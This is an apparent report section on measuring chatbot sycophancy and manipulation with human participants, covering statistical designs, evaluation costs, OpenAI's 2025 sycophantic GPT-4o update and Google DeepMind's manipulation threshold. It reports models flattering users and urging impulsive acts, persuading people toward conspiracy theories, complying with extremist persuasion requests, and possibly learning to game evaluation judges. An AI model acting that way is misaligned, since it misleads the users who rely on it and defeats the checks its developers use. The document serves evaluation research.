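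### Borrowing from research on human pairs

Psychologists developed this kind of analysis for people who interact with one another. *Social Relations Modeling Information* (Kenny, 1998) explains the social relations model with the example of how much Sandy trusts Mark. Her actor effect is how much she trusts people in general, and his partner effect is how much people in general trust him. The relationship effect is any trust she has in him beyond what these two effects predict. In an evaluation of AI, the actor, partner and relationship effects correspond to the person, model and pair effects.

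Kenny's *Mathematics of the SRM* warns against using the variance of people's averages as the actor variance, because each average also contains relationship variance and error. In an example with six people, the actor effects have a raw variance of 1.772, but the corrected estimate is 1.306. The raw figure would be even higher with fewer partners. In the invented example with 20 people, the models' averages would likewise have a variance of 0.125, although the true variance between models is 0.10. When the true variance is close to zero, the corrected estimate can be negative, and researchers usually report it as zero.

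The social relations model needs two changes before it fits people and chatbots. The first is needed because people and chatbots don't swap roles. Koster, Leckie and colleagues (2019), in *Tutorial*, a guide to software for the model, point out that it assumes everyone both rates others and is rated by them. Researchers can then ask whether trusting people are also trusted, but they can't answer that question when people rate chatbots and are never rated themselves.

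Losing the second role also removes a check on the pair effect. In one of Koster and colleagues' examples, employees named the colleagues they went to for advice. Pairs accounted for about 43% of the variance, but each employee answered only once about each colleague, so this share includes noise. The choices tended to be mutual, with a correlation of 0.73 between the two sides, which is evidence that much of the share was real because independent mistakes would not produce such a match. A chatbot gives no comparable answer about the user, so the evaluator has to rely on repeated conversations to separate the pair effect from noise.

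The closest existing design is the asymmetric block design, in which everyone in one group meets everyone in another but nobody in their own. *The Social-Relations Model for Asymmetric-Block-Design Data* is a tutorial on analysing it. In *A Dyadic IRT Model*, Gin, Sim and colleagues (2019) used speed-dating data with this structure and found mutual attraction that the two people's individual traits did not fully explain. They separated the pair effect from error by using several questions about each date instead of repeated dates. This is risky with chatbots because a user whose conversation goes badly by chance may give low answers to every question about it, and the analysis will then count that chance result as a pair effect.

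The second change is to treat the models as fixed, which means reporting the differences between the models tested and claiming nothing about others. Kenny's version treats both the people and the models as samples from larger populations. That is reasonable for a few hundred users, but evaluators usually test only a handful of models, chosen because people use them. Even if the evaluator knew each model's average exactly, a variance of 0.10 estimated from four models would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.03 to 1.4. The people and pairs can still be treated as samples. Koster and colleagues suggest a similar approach when data come from only a few groups.

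The actor-partner interdependence model has a different purpose. Instead of dividing up variation, it estimates how much each side's behaviour predicts its own later behaviour and its partner's. Adapted from the equations in Liu (2025), in *A Hybrid APIM-CFGM Model for Longitudinal Non-Exchangeable Dyads*, a version for a user and a chatbot would be

User's certainty = mean + s₁ × user's earlier certainty + p₁ × model's earlier agreement + error

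Model's agreement = mean + s₂ × model's earlier agreement + p₂ × user's earlier certainty + error

The two p terms measure the two directions of influence in the loop where user and model make each other more extreme. They need separate values because the user and the model have different roles. Liu notes that a study that analyses only one member's outcome is not truly dyadic. Most experiments on how chatbots affect users are of this kind. When estimated from ordinary conversations, the p terms are only correlations, so they can't replace experiments with rewritten messages.

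Liu combines this model with the common fate model, which treats both members' scores as signs of one shared state. The common fate model is the closest statistical counterpart to a joint process, but a shared topic can also make both scores rise together.

### The evidence on social traits

No published study appears to have divided the variation in sycophancy, manipulation or perceived empathy between real people, several models and their pairs. The best existing data for doing so come from Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*. They had 530 people from 52 countries each talk to four models in four kinds of conversation, one of them about emotional wellbeing. The models were:

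- an ordinary Llama model
- the same model after further training on the pooled ratings of many people
- a version that had also learned from the individual user's own earlier ratings
- a Llama model with a description of the user in its system prompt

On a scale from 0 to 100, people rated the model with pooled training 4.3 points above the ordinary model and the individually tailored model 5.8 points above the ordinary model, so tailoring to the individual added about 1.5 points. This small gain could mean that people lack strong, lasting preferences for particular ways of replying. It could also reflect the method, since the ratings used for the tailoring were two years old and the model stored what it had learned about each person in a very compact form. Pair effects could therefore be larger than this method captured.

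Kirk and colleagues also replaced the participants with simulated users. They gave GPT-4o each participant's profile, had it talk to all four models, and asked it to rank them. Overall, it put the models in the same order as people did. The correlation between the two sets of results was 0.98, although a high correlation is easier to get by chance with only four models. But GPT-4o picked the same favourite as the person it was imitating only 32% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When it read the person's real conversations instead of holding its own, it was right 40% of the time. In terms of the equation, the simulated users reproduced the model effects but little of what was particular to each person's choices.

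Even a perfect simulator could not have scored 100%, because people's judgements are inconsistent. When participants both rated and ranked the same four conversations, the one they rated highest was also the one they ranked first only 69% of the time. Some of the error in a score therefore comes from the act of rating and would remain even if the conversation were identical.

The main analysis of the ratings includes an effect for each person but not for each combination of person and model, so it does not show how much of the variation in ratings comes from the pair. Kirk and colleagues have released the data, so another researcher could estimate this by treating the four kinds of conversation as repeated measurements of each pair. An LLM judge also scored the replies for sycophancy, and the same analysis of those scores could show whether some people draw flattery from every model and others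 only from certain ones. The tailored model was different for every user, so it would have to be analysed separately.

Other researchers have divided the variance in related scores, but without real people as conversation partners. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models played people with different degrees of ADHD symptoms. The assigned persona accounted for 89.5% of the variance in observers' ratings and the choice of model for 2.6%. In *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026), models were the raters. The choice of model accounted for 30.0% of the variance, the person for 10.5%, and the combination of the two for 8.1%.

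These results don't conflict, because the first study deliberately used personas ranging from mild to severe, which made the persona's share large. A share depends on how varied the people and models in the study are, so an evaluator can't apply it to a different group. The depression study also gives reason to be cautious about LLM judges. If several judges score the conversations, the equation needs a term for the judge. *Interrater Reliability for Interdependent Social Network Data* adds such a term to the social relations model for human raters.

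### Pairs that do better than either member

Research on task performance offers more evidence, but it often tests for synergy, which means that a person and an AI together do better than either alone. Synergy can occur without pair effects. If everyone scores ten points higher with any model than either would alone, every pair shows synergy, but no combination gains more than another. Pair effects may also be large when the average gain is zero, because some combinations gain and others lose.

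*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. When people were better than the AI, the combination did 0.46 better than people alone. When the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone. In one experiment on classifying birds, people got 81% right, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. The team that ran the bird experiment also tested spotting fake hotel reviews, where people got 55% right, the AI 73% and the combination 69%.

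Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the same experiments to check whether participants had received the feedback and practice they needed to learn this. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and in over 95% of the systems a person made the final decision after seeing an AI's output. The averages are therefore a poor guide to conversations with current chatbots.

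In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) derive mathematical conditions for a human-AI pair to outperform both the person and the AI. If the pair always keeps a decision that the person and AI agree on, it beats the AI only if the person corrects the AI's mistakes more often than they wrongly overrule it. With eight corrections and five wrong overrulings in 100 cases, the pair gets three more cases right than the AI would alone. For the pair to beat the person as well, the AI must prevent more of the person's mistakes than it causes. In seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues found what they call a dominance trap, where a much stronger AI leads people to stop correcting it.

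*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2025) is the most relevant study for chatbots. It had 667 people answer questions alone and then with either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. The questions covered maths, physics and moral reasoning, according to Northeastern University's *Want to get better at using AI?*. Working alone, people got about 56% right, GPT-4o 71% and Llama 39%. After adjusting for question difficulty and people's ability, Riedl and Weidmann estimate that GPT-4o improved people's performance by 29 percentage points and Llama by 23. As in the ChatBench study, the large gap between the models alone became small when people used them.

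Their analysis uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's abilities and the difficulty of questions at the same time. In simplified form, it gives each person two abilities:

Log-odds of a right answer alone = solo ability − difficulty

Log-odds of a right answer with AI = collaborative ability + model's contribution − difficulty

A statistical model that gave each person two abilities, one for answering alone and one for answering with AI, predicted their answers clearly better than a model with one. This suggests that doing well with AI takes more than being good at the questions. People who were better at working out what others know and think, a skill psychologists call theory of mind, did better with AI but not alone. Some participants typed "Help me answer this question" without including the question. Others told the chatbot they were bad at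 maths and asked for an explanation suitable for a 12-year-old.

Riedl and Weidmann also found that the quality of the AI's replies varied with moment-to-moment changes in a person's perspective-taking. This makes it less likely that the link only reflects differences between people, such as education. But effort also changes from moment to moment, and someone trying harder may write messages that are both more considerate and more informative. A better test of the cause would be to ask a random half of the participants to explain what they already know before each question.

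The collaborative ability is a person effect because it describes how well someone works with AI in general. Each person worked with only one of the two models, so the study can't show whether some people work better with GPT-4o and others with Llama. The study also measured correct answers, but someone who is good at getting maths help from a chatbot may be no better than others at resisting its flattery.

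### Testing claims of emergence

Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, propose a stricter test for anyone who says that a behaviour emerges from a human-AI pair. They start from mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The information that a person H and an AI A together carry about an outcome Y divides into four parts:

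I(H, A; Y) = unique to H + unique to A + redundant + synergistic

Redundant information is available from either side alone, while synergistic information is available only from the two together. By their criterion, a behaviour is emergent only if the synergistic part is greater than zero.

In an invented example, half of users want comfort and half want advice. The chatbot offers one or the other at random, and users feel understood when, and only when, they get what they wanted. An observer who knows only what the user wanted or only what the chatbot offered can't tell whether the user felt understood, but one who knows both can. Together, the two facts provide one bit of information about the outcome, all of it synergistic, meaning it is available only from the combination.

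Synergistic information doesn't prove that either side responded to the other, since the chatbot in this example never read the user's message. To test for a response, the evaluator still needs to compare live and replayed conversations. The result also depends on what varies in the study, as a share of variance does. If the chatbot always gave advice, the outcome would depend only on what the user wanted, so the whole bit would count as unique to the user.

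A researcher who claims that empathy emerges in conversation must specify the parts (such as the user's messages and the model's replies), the outcome and the timescale. They must also choose a definition of redundancy, because the standard equations have four unknowns and only three constraints. A common definition is the smaller of I(H; Y) and I(A; Y). Riedl and Rosas recommend checking whether the conclusion holds under other definitions.

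For processes that unfold over time, such as a user and a chatbot becoming more extreme together, they describe another test:

Ψ = I(whole now; whole later) − I(user now; whole later) − I(model now; whole later)

Here the "whole" could be a measure of how extreme the conversation has become. If Ψ is positive, the state of the whole conversation provides more information about its future than the user's and the model's contributions do when measured separately and added together. But if the user and the model mirror each other, the formula subtracts the same information twice. Ψ can then be negative even when there is synergy, so a negative result doesn't rule out emergence. The calculations also need a lot of data.

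Riedl and Rosas apply their criterion to the experiment with 667 people. Participants improved even on questions that the AI could not solve alone, so they can't simply have copied its answers. Riedl and Rosas argue that this improvement is synergistic. However, a model that gets a question wrong may still supply a useful formula, or answer correctly when someone phrases the question differently. They also define any knowledge that the chatbot draws out of the user as synergistic. A control group that reconsidered the questions without AI would show how much of the improvement depended on the chatbot.

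They acknowledge that the synergy in this experiment seems to come from people adapting to the AI, with little sign of the reverse. They also note that a study with a single AI partner can't isolate the pair effect. A result can therefore count as emergent on their criterion but as the person's general skill in the variance model. Anyone who reports that a trait "emerges in interaction" should state whether they tested for emergence on this criterion or for a pair effect.

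### Where the estimates go wrong

When a study includes only a few models, one unusual model can dominate the results. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) put simulated users that ran on different models into shared groups and analysed how many comments their posts received. The share of variance in comment counts attributed to the model rose from 6.0% in groups with two models to 30.5% in groups with four. Most of the increase came from one model, gpt-oss. An evaluator should repeat the analysis, leaving out each model in turn.

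Crossed designs are prone to carry-over, where one conversation affects the next. After an hour with a flattering chatbot, a neutral one may seem cold. Someone who has described a quarrel three times may have calmed down by the fourth. With four models, the evaluator can divide people between the orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB, so that each model appears once in every position and directly follows every other model once. This balances the effect of simple carry-over on the models' averages, but not carry-over that affects some people more than others, which can look like a pair effect. Kirk and colleagues had people talk to all four models side by side. That removes the order of sessions, but it encourages direct comparisons that users of a single chatbot would not make.

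Carry-over is most serious when the outcome is a change in belief. Once one model has persuaded a person, they can't return to their original opinion before talking to the next. The evaluator can use a different topic for each conversation and vary which model gets which topic, or use a nested design, in which each person talks to only one model and the study needs more people.

People also use rating scales differently. If Ann is simply more generous than Ben, her person effect absorbs the difference. It's harder to deal with people who spread their ratings more widely:

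| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 3 | 9 |
| Ben | 5 | 7 |

Both prefer B, and they may have had equally good and bad conversations. But based on the averages, each would be expected to give A a 4 and B an 8, so the analysis finds a one-point pair effect in every cell. Converting the ratings to rankings removes this effect but also hides any real difference in how strongly Ann and Ben reacted. A better check is to have everyone first rate the same few recorded conversations. If Ann's ratings of those are also about three times as spread out as Ben's, the apparent pair effect probably comes from how they use the scale.

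## Choosing a test and using its result in a release decision

Companies update their chatbots too often to run a long trial for every new version. GPT-4o had five major updates in its first year in ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Experiments with people can also be large. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people to compare AI with skilled human persuaders. Evaluators therefore have to decide which claims justify a long or large trial.

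### From the sentence to the cheapest test

The evaluator can start by writing down the claim that the result should support, then look for the cheapest test that would give a different result if the claim were false. The costs below use Dou and colleagues' figures of about 10 cents for a simulated conversation and at least five dollars for one with a person. The times are rough estimates for a team that already has its prompts and software.

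| Sentence | Cheapest adequate test | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It sides with users who are wrong less often than the last model did, in reply to messages like these" | Fixed prompts, with the same judge for both models | 2,000 replies: under $200 | Hours |
| "That is still true when it has notes on the user" | The same prompts in the finished product, with real and irrelevant histories | A few dozen volunteers to supply histories | Weeks |
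| "It gives in less often during a long argument" | Simulated users, checked against real ones | 2,000 conversations: $200, plus the check | Days, plus weeks for the first check |
| "Users feel better understood" | Live chats, rated by the people in them | 800 conversations: $4,000 | Weeks |
| "One conversation doesn't make users who are at fault less likely to apologise" | Live chats with a comparison group and a follow-up survey | 800 people: $4,000, plus the follow-up | One or two months |
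| "Regular use doesn't make people see less of their friends" | A randomised trial over several weeks | 1,000 people with 12 conversations each: $60,000 | Months |

A cheap test can sometimes settle a claim from lower down the table. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) instructed several models to argue for a conspiracy theory, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused. An evaluator can tell from the replies alone that a chatbot won't talk anyone into a theory it refuses to argue for. Similarly, if a model fails a static test badly enough, the developer can reject it without recruiting participants.

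No test can show that users will not be led into bad decisions. Suppose 1,000 people talk to a chatbot and none makes a bad decision because of it. The true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, since at that rate a group of 1,000 would have no bad decisions about 5% of the time (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and 0.3% of them is 1.5 million people. The evaluator has to make a narrower claim, such as "fewer than 0.3% of adults like those tested made a worse decision about their savings than they would have made without the chatbot".

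Measuring whether an AI influenced someone's decision requires a comparison group, because people are bad at reporting what influenced them. *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* (Wright, 2026) reports that 86% of the participants in one study followed Claude's advice, but only a small fraction acknowledged that it had played a part in their decision.

### Turning an expensive test into a cheap screen

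An evaluator who has run an expensive test once can use it to calibrate a cheaper one:

1. Run the live experiment with several versions of the chatbot that differ in the behaviour of interest. One version isn't enough, because it gives only one point through which to draw a line.
2. Run a static test on the same versions and measure several behaviours that might explain the effect on people.
3. Find the behaviour, or combination of behaviours, that best predicts the effect.
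4. Check the prediction on versions that played no part in step 3.
5. Choose a cut-off that allows for the typical error of the prediction.

In an invented example, the live experiment measures how many points a chatbot adds to people's belief that they were in the right. The static test measures the percentage of replies that side with a user who was in the wrong. The best-fitting line is

Effect on people = 0.1 + 0.02 × static score

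The company has decided not to release a chatbot with an effect above 1 point. The line reaches 1 point at a static score of 45%, but its predictions are typically wrong by 0.2 points. Allowing for twice that error gives two cut-offs:

Safe to pass: (1 − 0.1 − 0.4) / 0.02 = 25%

Safe to reject: (1 − 0.1 + 0.4) / 0.02 = 65%

The company needs to run the live experiment only for models that score from 25% to 65%. A more accurate screen would narrow this range, so fewer models would need the experiment.

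Real screens may be much less accurate. In the 2025 study of political persuasion, the number of checkable claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion between conditions. Predicting persuasion from that count would reduce the typical error by only about 25% compared with ignoring it (1 − √(1 − 0.44) ≈ 0.25). The count could help a developer choose which versions to test on people, but it couldn't replace those tests.

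A screen for how far people change their minds also doesn't measure whether they move towards the truth. When Costello and colleagues allowed the models to lie, the models could substantially raise belief in a conspiracy theory as well as lower it, and the truth had no consistent advantage. People rated the chatbot as more informative when it argued for the theory. Prompting the model to give only accurate information made it far less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. So for this kind of harm, the evaluator also needs to screen for accuracy, and has to run both screens with the product's system prompt.

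### When the screen expires

The line between a static score and an effect on people holds only under the conditions in which the evaluator fitted it. Four changes call for a new live experiment, though often a smaller one:

- **A new model.** It may influence people in a way that the old versions did not. If earlier chatbots flattered users openly and a new one does it by selecting convenient facts, a count of compliments will miss the change.
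- **New users.** A screen fitted on adults discussing quarrels with friends may not work for teenagers, or for people in a mental health crisis, even if the chatbot's replies are the same.
- **New features.** In Jain and colleagues' study, a memory profile moved Gemini from the least sycophantic of five models to the second most. A bare-prompt score from before the feature existed would be useless afterwards.
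- **Training against the screen.** If developers reward a model for a low score, it may learn to avoid whatever the judge looks for while the effect on users stays the same.

Training can spoil a useful measure even when nobody intends to cheat. OpenAI collected thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with good reason, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. In April 2025 it added these ratings to the rewards used to train GPT-4o, and they probably helped make the model more sycophantic. To check for this, an evaluator can keep some prompts private, never train on them, and compare their scores with those on the public prompts. This comparison can detect a model that has learned the particular prompts, but only another experiment with people can show whether it has learned to satisfy the judge.

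### How OpenAI released a sycophantic update

OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on Thursday, 24 April 2025, and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. The company changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

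The update had gone through four kinds of review. Offline evaluations, which are static tests, covered maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. Safety evaluations tested mainly for harm by malicious users, and also covered high-stakes subjects such as suicide. Experts talked to the model in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version, and the company compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old version.

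The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. But nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and none of the tests required for release measured it. The company was researching mirroring and emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process.

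OpenAI then had to weigh favourable numbers against the testers' unease. It released the update because users had liked it, and later said this was "the wrong call".

The A/B test measured the pair, with real users. The problem was that it measured whether people liked the chatbot, and people tend to like sycophantic chatbots. A static test for sycophancy would probably have been more useful, since much of the behaviour OpenAI describes is visible in individual replies. Nobody can be sure, because neither of the company's accounts gives scores for the model before release.

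An invented calculation shows why the users' approval should not have outweighed the testers' doubts. Suppose that one update in ten is too sycophantic, and that users like 90% of the sycophantic updates and 70% of the good ones. If users like an update, the chance that it is too sycophantic is

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.7) = 12.5%

The good result has made the problem slightly more likely. Now suppose testers feel uneasy about 60% of sycophantic updates and 15% of good ones, whether or not users like them. If they feel uneasy about this update, the odds that it is sycophantic rise fourfold, from 1:7 to 4:7, which is a chance of 4 in 11, or 36%. With a risk that high, a few more days of testing would be well worth the delay.

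OpenAI's explanation of the cause is tentative. The update combined several changes, including the use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, better use of memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but together they seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it generally did so.

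In the first account, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and said it would weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. That is only a partial remedy, because someone with a false belief may stay satisfied with the chatbot that encouraged it. OpenAI also planned to let users choose between several default personalities. But in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, more than half the people given a choice of three chatbots chose the sycophantic one.

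The second account, published on 2 May, deals with the release process. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to it and to treat behavioural problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good. It also planned to give more weight to interactive testing and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before launch. These commitments address the failure more directly, since under them the testers' doubts could have stopped the update. OpenAI must still judge how much doubt is enough to block a launch.

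### Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold

OpenAI's testers had no agreed level of sycophancy at which to stop a release, but Google DeepMind has defined such a level for manipulation, at least in words. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out "critical capability levels", at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless the company takes precautions. A model reaches the level for manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, enough that it could reasonably be expected to add to harm on a severe scale. The company compares this harm with what would happen without generative AI, and calls the level exploratory.

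This is a threshold for effects on people, so counting manipulative replies can't show whether a model has reached it. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) therefore relied mainly on an experiment with 610 people in the UK, a forerunner of the nine described earlier. Some participants talked to a model that was told to persuade them and given manipulative tactics it could use, while others read cards. On most measures, the AI changed beliefs and behaviour significantly more than the cards did, but Gemini 3 Pro did not differ significantly from its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company concluded that the new model had not reached the critical level.

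Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, both when instructed to persuade and when it only had to help a simulated user decide. A developer who screened models by counting cues, the cheaper test, would have flagged the new model as more dangerous, although Google DeepMind found no evidence that it was more effective at manipulation.

That finding is weaker than it sounds because the AI condition had only 421 people. Even with that many people per model, the difference between two models would have to be at least about 10 percentage points for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it, assuming an outcome rate near 50%. Models could therefore become noticeably more manipulative with each generation without any single comparison being statistically significant. Comparing each new model with the same early model, as well as with its predecessor, would make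 a gradual rise easier to detect.

The company also sets an "alert threshold" below each critical level to warn it that a model might reach that level before the next full assessment. It reported that Gemini 3 Pro's results on manipulation were not near this threshold, but gave no figure for the threshold. If a model reaches an alert threshold but still seems far from the critical level, the framework allows the company to change the threshold. That may be sensible when the first threshold was a guess, but outsiders can't check the decision without the numbers. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, also concludes that the framework relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

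Between full assessments, Google DeepMind may use lighter versions of its tests, including automated ones, as the kind of screen described above, to confirm that an updated model is still below a critical level. The company repeats the full assessment only if an update brings meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance that could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk. It judges this partly from the model's size and its scores on general benchmarks. This rule suits weapons and hacking risks, which grow with the model's capabilities. It would probably not have triggered a full assessment for a change like the one in GPT-4o, which OpenAI had expected to be fairly subtle. For social traits, changes to a chatbot's personality, reward signals or memory should also trigger a new assessment.

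### Whether a capable model is willing

The threshold concerns what a model can do to people when someone sets it up to manipulate them. The danger also depends on how easily someone can do that, which a static test can measure. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (February 2026), Kowal, Timm and colleagues asked recent models to persuade people on subjects such as radicalisation and child sexual abuse. GPT and Claude models almost never complied, but Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request without having to be tricked past its safeguards.

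Yet independent testers working with Google DeepMind had sent Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on extremism and threats to democracy and found a low rate of overtly harmful replies. They used different prompts and a different standard, under which a politely argued case for an extreme view might not count as overtly harmful. A low rate is hard to interpret unless the evaluator publishes examples of replies it did and did not count as harmful.

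The choice of human baseline also matters. Beating a set of cards is a modest achievement, but the AI systems that Hackenburg and colleagues tested also beat world championship debaters and professional canvassers. They were nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children. After coaching, the human experts could match the AI only when it was limited to human speed and length. A company could therefore weaken a chatbot's influence by limiting the speed and length of its replies. Evaluators should test the chatbot under the same limits that will apply when people use it.

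These results don't show how much harm to expect after release. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), Tadepalli argues that AI is extremely persuasive in studies but that there is no evidence of such power in the real world. If that is right, a model could exceed a threshold based on experiments and still do little damage, perhaps because few people would choose to spend ten minutes arguing with a stranger's chatbot. But influence in private conversations would be hard to see from outside, and a chatbot that people consult every day already has their attention.

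### What system cards cover

When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a report on how it tested the model and what it found. The 2026 cards cover manipulation alongside much more familiar dangers. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses it as a dual-use capability, along with cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) devotes about 15 pages to manipulation, compared with about three for Gemini 3 Pro. Most of those pages assess the model against the critical level, and a separate section covers external testing.

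Both companies treat manipulation as something a malicious person might do with a model. This leaves out sycophancy, the more ordinary case in which nobody means any harm but the chatbot agrees with its user too much. Google DeepMind's framework does not include sycophancy among its risks, although the company says its other safety practices deal with risks outside the framework. Readers interested in sycophancy or users' wellbeing therefore have to look beyond the sections on severe risks. It helps to check first whether any figure found there comes from single replies, simulated conversations or real users.

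### European law and American field tests

European law also treats manipulation largely by its results. Article 5 of the AI Act bans an AI system only if several conditions hold together, and each calls for its own evidence:

| Condition | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Its replies and instructions |
| It appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision | What people understood, compared with a control group |
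| They decide something they would not otherwise have decided | A randomised comparison |
| The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to | Records of harm, or an estimate of its likelihood |

A static test can contribute evidence for the first row. The second and third need human participants, and the last usually needs evidence from outside the laboratory. The ban applies whether the system is designed to distort people's behaviour or only has that effect.

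The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, is a voluntary guide to meeting the Act's requirements for general-purpose models. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most advanced models should assess, and focuses on manipulation that distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. A chatbot that persuades one user not to apologise to a friend would probably fall outside both the ban and this definition, so companies that want to prevent this would have to set their own limits.

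The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) designed its ARIA programme to test AI applications at three levels. Model testing checks whether the application does what its developer claims. In red-teaming, testers try to make it misbehave. In field testing, people use it much as they would in everyday life. Testing one application at all three levels can show which failures appear only with ordinary users, and whether the two cheaper levels predicted the field results. The pilot used tasks such as planning meals and discussing television series without giving away the plot, so it offers little evidence about empathy or sycophancy, but the design would work well for testing both.

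### What to report

Anyone who relies on a result needs enough detail to see which claim it supports. The table shows what an evaluator should report, with Google DeepMind's experiment on Gemini 3 Pro as an example.

| Item | What to state | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The sentence that the test should support | The model has not reached the critical level for manipulation |
| Model | The version, and whether it ran in the finished product | Several versions during development; published results are for the final one |
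| Users | Who they were, how the evaluator recruited them, and how many dropped out | 610 people in the UK, recruited online |
| Turns | How many, and who could end the conversation | More than one; number not given |
| Context | The system prompt, and any history or notes on the user | Instructions to persuade, with optional manipulative tactics |
| Rater | Who or what produced the score | Participants' own opinions, and their willingness to donate or sign a petition |
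| Comparison | What the other group saw or did | Cards with common arguments; also Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Uncertainty | The range of plausible values, and the smallest difference that the test could detect | Whether differences were significant; smallest detectable difference not given |
| Decision rule | The result that would have stopped the release, fixed in advance | An alert threshold, with no figure published |
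| Expiry | The changes after which the result no longer applies | New capabilities or a material increase in performance |
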